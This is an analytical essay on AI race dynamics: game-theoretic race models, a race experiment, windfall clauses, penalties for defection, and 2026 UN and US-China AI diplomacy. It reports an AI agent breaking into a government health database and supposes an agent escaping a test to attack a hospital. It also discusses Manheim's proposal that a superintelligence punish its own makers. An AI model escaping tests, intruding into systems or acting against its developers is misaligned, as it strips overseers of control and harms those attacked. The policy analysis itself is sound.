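*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race more generally, with any number of teams, n. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

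A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

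The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut costs it ε/n, because its own lower safety matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity therefore settle on a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

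| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity always raises the risk. Extra teams raise it too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a strong winner more likely. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

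Surprisingly, information about rivals can lead a team to take fewer precautions. When the teams know the standings, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 at full enmity therefore takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. It would have taken more if it hadn't known how close its rival was.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements, so its apparent case against letting outside evaluators publish what each laboratory's models can do may not hold when laboratories can agree on limits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Laboratories may therefore need information about each other to keep an agreement, even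 though the same information can be dangerous before they have one. Inspectors could reduce this problem by confirming that a laboratory is within a limit without revealing how close it is to its rivals.

### How much one laboratory's restraint achieves

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled three laboratories in the period after AI automates machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power they use for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%.

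Laboratories go faster than they would under the common rule because each hopes to win the commercial prize and counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. When one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a rule that binds everyone. Rules about safety spending don't remove either incentive. Even if every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

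If every laboratory published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of competition in the model until racing laboratories behaved as the scenario assumed. The model therefore cannot show how strong competition really is. Its comparison of one laboratory holding back alone with all of them following a common rule is more useful, because it follows from the incentives and agrees with what companies say about their own position.

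*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some experimental evidence on how people behave in a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

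The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Attitudes to risk, which they measured separately, did not predict unsafe play either, but the opponent's last move did. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafely. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically weaker.

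These patterns came from an exploratory analysis of 338 people after the planned tests had failed. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that a warning about the size of the risk may slow a race less than evidence that the other side has slowed down.

### Making it less bad to lose

The worked game changes if losing isn't so bad. Suppose each party values a rival's safe success at 80 instead of 0, which in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues lowers enmity from 1 to 0.2. The chances of winning and of disaster stay the same:

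| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 85.5 | 65.6 |
| Race | 78.4 | 63 |

Now restraint is better whatever the rival does, so neither party needs to trust the other. This holds as long as losing is worth more than about 73. Below about 62, each party races whatever the other does. Between those values, each does best by copying what it expects the other to do, so inspections and regular talks could determine whether they show restraint or race.

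A windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extremely large profits, would make losing the race less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. If the prize in the worked game were simply money, the winner would have to share at least 42% of it to make restraint the better choice in every case, and few companies would sign such a promise. But some benefits of AGI are not used up when people share them. A winner that published a cure for cancer would still have the cure, so the loser could get most of the medical benefit while the winner gave up little.

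Unlike new medicines, military power gained by one side weakens the other. A Chinese leader who expects the United States to use superintelligence to dictate terms to Beijing will see almost no value in losing the race, however many medicines Washington promises, and an American president may reason the same way about China. A promise to share the benefits also works only if the loser believes the winner will keep it once nobody can force it to. Joint ownership of the most advanced systems, or data centres that each side can disable, would be more convincing than a pledge, but harder to negotiate.

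### Punishing defection

Penalties reduce the value of winning by cheating. In the original game, a party that races alone gets 24.5 more than it would under mutual restraint. If cheats had more than a 34% chance of losing the whole prize, a party would no longer gain by racing against a restrained rival. If it expected its rival to cheat too, that chance would have to reach 77% before it held back.

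*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks a limit on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by it. Unusually, the enforcer would be the superintelligence itself. Manheim expects a superintelligence that shares human values to understand treachery, and if it learned that its makers had broken a widely supported agreement, it could punish them or refuse to reward them. Enough publicity beforehand would put the agreement into its training data, making the agreement very hard to hide from it. Companies and governments would still have to write the limits.

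The proposal would take few resources, and it needs fewer parties to agree than a treaty does, because a developer tempted to cheat only has to worry that the system might act on the agreement. One objection is that a developer could build a system that obeys its owner and ignores everyone else's norms. Manheim replies that nobody could trust such a system, so building it would be self-defeating. A government that wanted obedient soldiers and informers would probably disagree, and would be more afraid of a system that might turn on it. The proposal is also in tension with other limits, because developers do not fully control a machine that can punish them. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems about right.

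Ordinary penalties such as sanctions take months or years to hurt, and a state that already had a superintelligence might be able to ignore them. A penalty therefore has to take effect while the violator is still training the system, and the other parties have to discover the violation early enough to impose it.

### The United Nations takes up frontier AI

Governments spent much of 2026 discussing AI, but made few commitments that would change these incentives. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A 40-member scientific panel, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented its first annual report there. The report restated Collingridge's dilemma. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

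The dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings. The United States took part only at the working level. Some participants at a later Brookings discussion called the meeting abstract. The dialogue's present mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired the Council that month, called the meeting, and the timing helped its case. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that on the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

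The guests asked for more than most governments offered. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

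The states disagreed about who should make rules. France's foreign minister wanted common rules within the UN and said AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had said at the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

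The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but this meeting was a briefing. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could not impose a limit on either country without that country's consent.

### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump's public reasoning resembles that of a player in the first version of the game. In September he played down the need to check AI development, said he was worried about losing America's edge over China, and argued that winning would help address the risks (ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). The last claim has some merit, because an American laboratory that was far enough ahead could slow down at the critical moment without being overtaken. But the lead helps only if the laboratory does slow down, and Trump has opposed rules that would require it to.

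China's official language is more cautious. At the Security Council in 2023, its delegation warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse". In *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, published by the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) reports that the authorities released the third version of an AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, which updates China's risk classification and recommends technical and administrative countermeasures. At the Council that month, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked states to give development and safety equal weight.

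These statements are hard to reconcile with Trump's claim, the day after the Council meeting, that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and his remark that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). China does have a competitive reason to favour shared rules. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so a limit on the most advanced AI would hold back the United States more. That motive doesn't make the warnings insincere, and it may make a country that is behind easier to bring into an agreement. But a general call for human control commits Chinese developers to very little.

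### The incident hotline and the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington the same week and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

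The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

A hotline could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick and credible warning would give them another explanation. But the hotline needs a rule about when to call and people on duty who understand the technology. In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*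 (2026). A government may also hesitate to report an incident that reveals how capable its companies' models are.

Washington and Moscow agreed in 1963 to set up a nuclear hotline, which did not limit any weapons, and that summer they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. An AI hotline might likewise get officials used to talking before they negotiate anything harder.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they went slightly further. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*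 (2026)).

The most specific result was reported the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither limits what companies can train. "Involved" could also mean anything from planning an operation to clicking "approve".

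### What binds anyone

The Geneva dialogue, the Security Council briefing and the Shenzhen understandings created no penalty for training a dangerous model. Individual jurisdictions, such as the European Union and California, set the rules that carry penalties.

American export controls are also binding, and they restrict Chinese developers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the most advanced one China can buy with a licence. But the controls don't restrict American laboratories, so they are more a way for America to win the race than a way to slow it.

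Export controls on chips could improve or reduce safety. By preserving the American lead, they give American developers room to slow down without losing first place. They also show Chinese leaders that Washington intends to keep China behind, which raises enmity. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people who fell behind tended to take more risks. If the United States offered to relax some controls in exchange for inspections, access to chips could become an incentive to comply. But Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

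### States without a frontier developer

Most countries have no laboratory to restrain and could not win the race themselves. In the worked game, a bystander has a 95% chance of escaping disaster if both parties hold back and a 70% chance if both race. It therefore gains from restraint and has no temptation to cheat, but it also has no move in the game. Australia, for example, did not build the agent that got into its health statistics, and its government could not have stopped the test in which such an agent escapes.

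These governments are paying attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September mentioned it, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But limits are not the top priority for all of them. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and a health minister with too few doctors may worry more about getting access to AI than about what the next model might do. Many of these governments would see a limit that froze the present distribution of chips and expertise as a way of shutting them out.

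China and the United States are both offering smaller countries access. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is to be based in Shanghai. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June, among them the EU, Chile, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands. Smaller countries can use this competition to get better terms, but they may also end up in rival blocs, which would make it harder to agree on a common limit.

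Some countries have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, other members of Pax Silica supply minerals, and the EU controls access to a large market. If they acted together, they could make access to chips, materials or customers conditional on outside testing or a limit on training. Pax Silica could organise this pressure, but its members have so far agreed to work on supply-chain security and faster growth.
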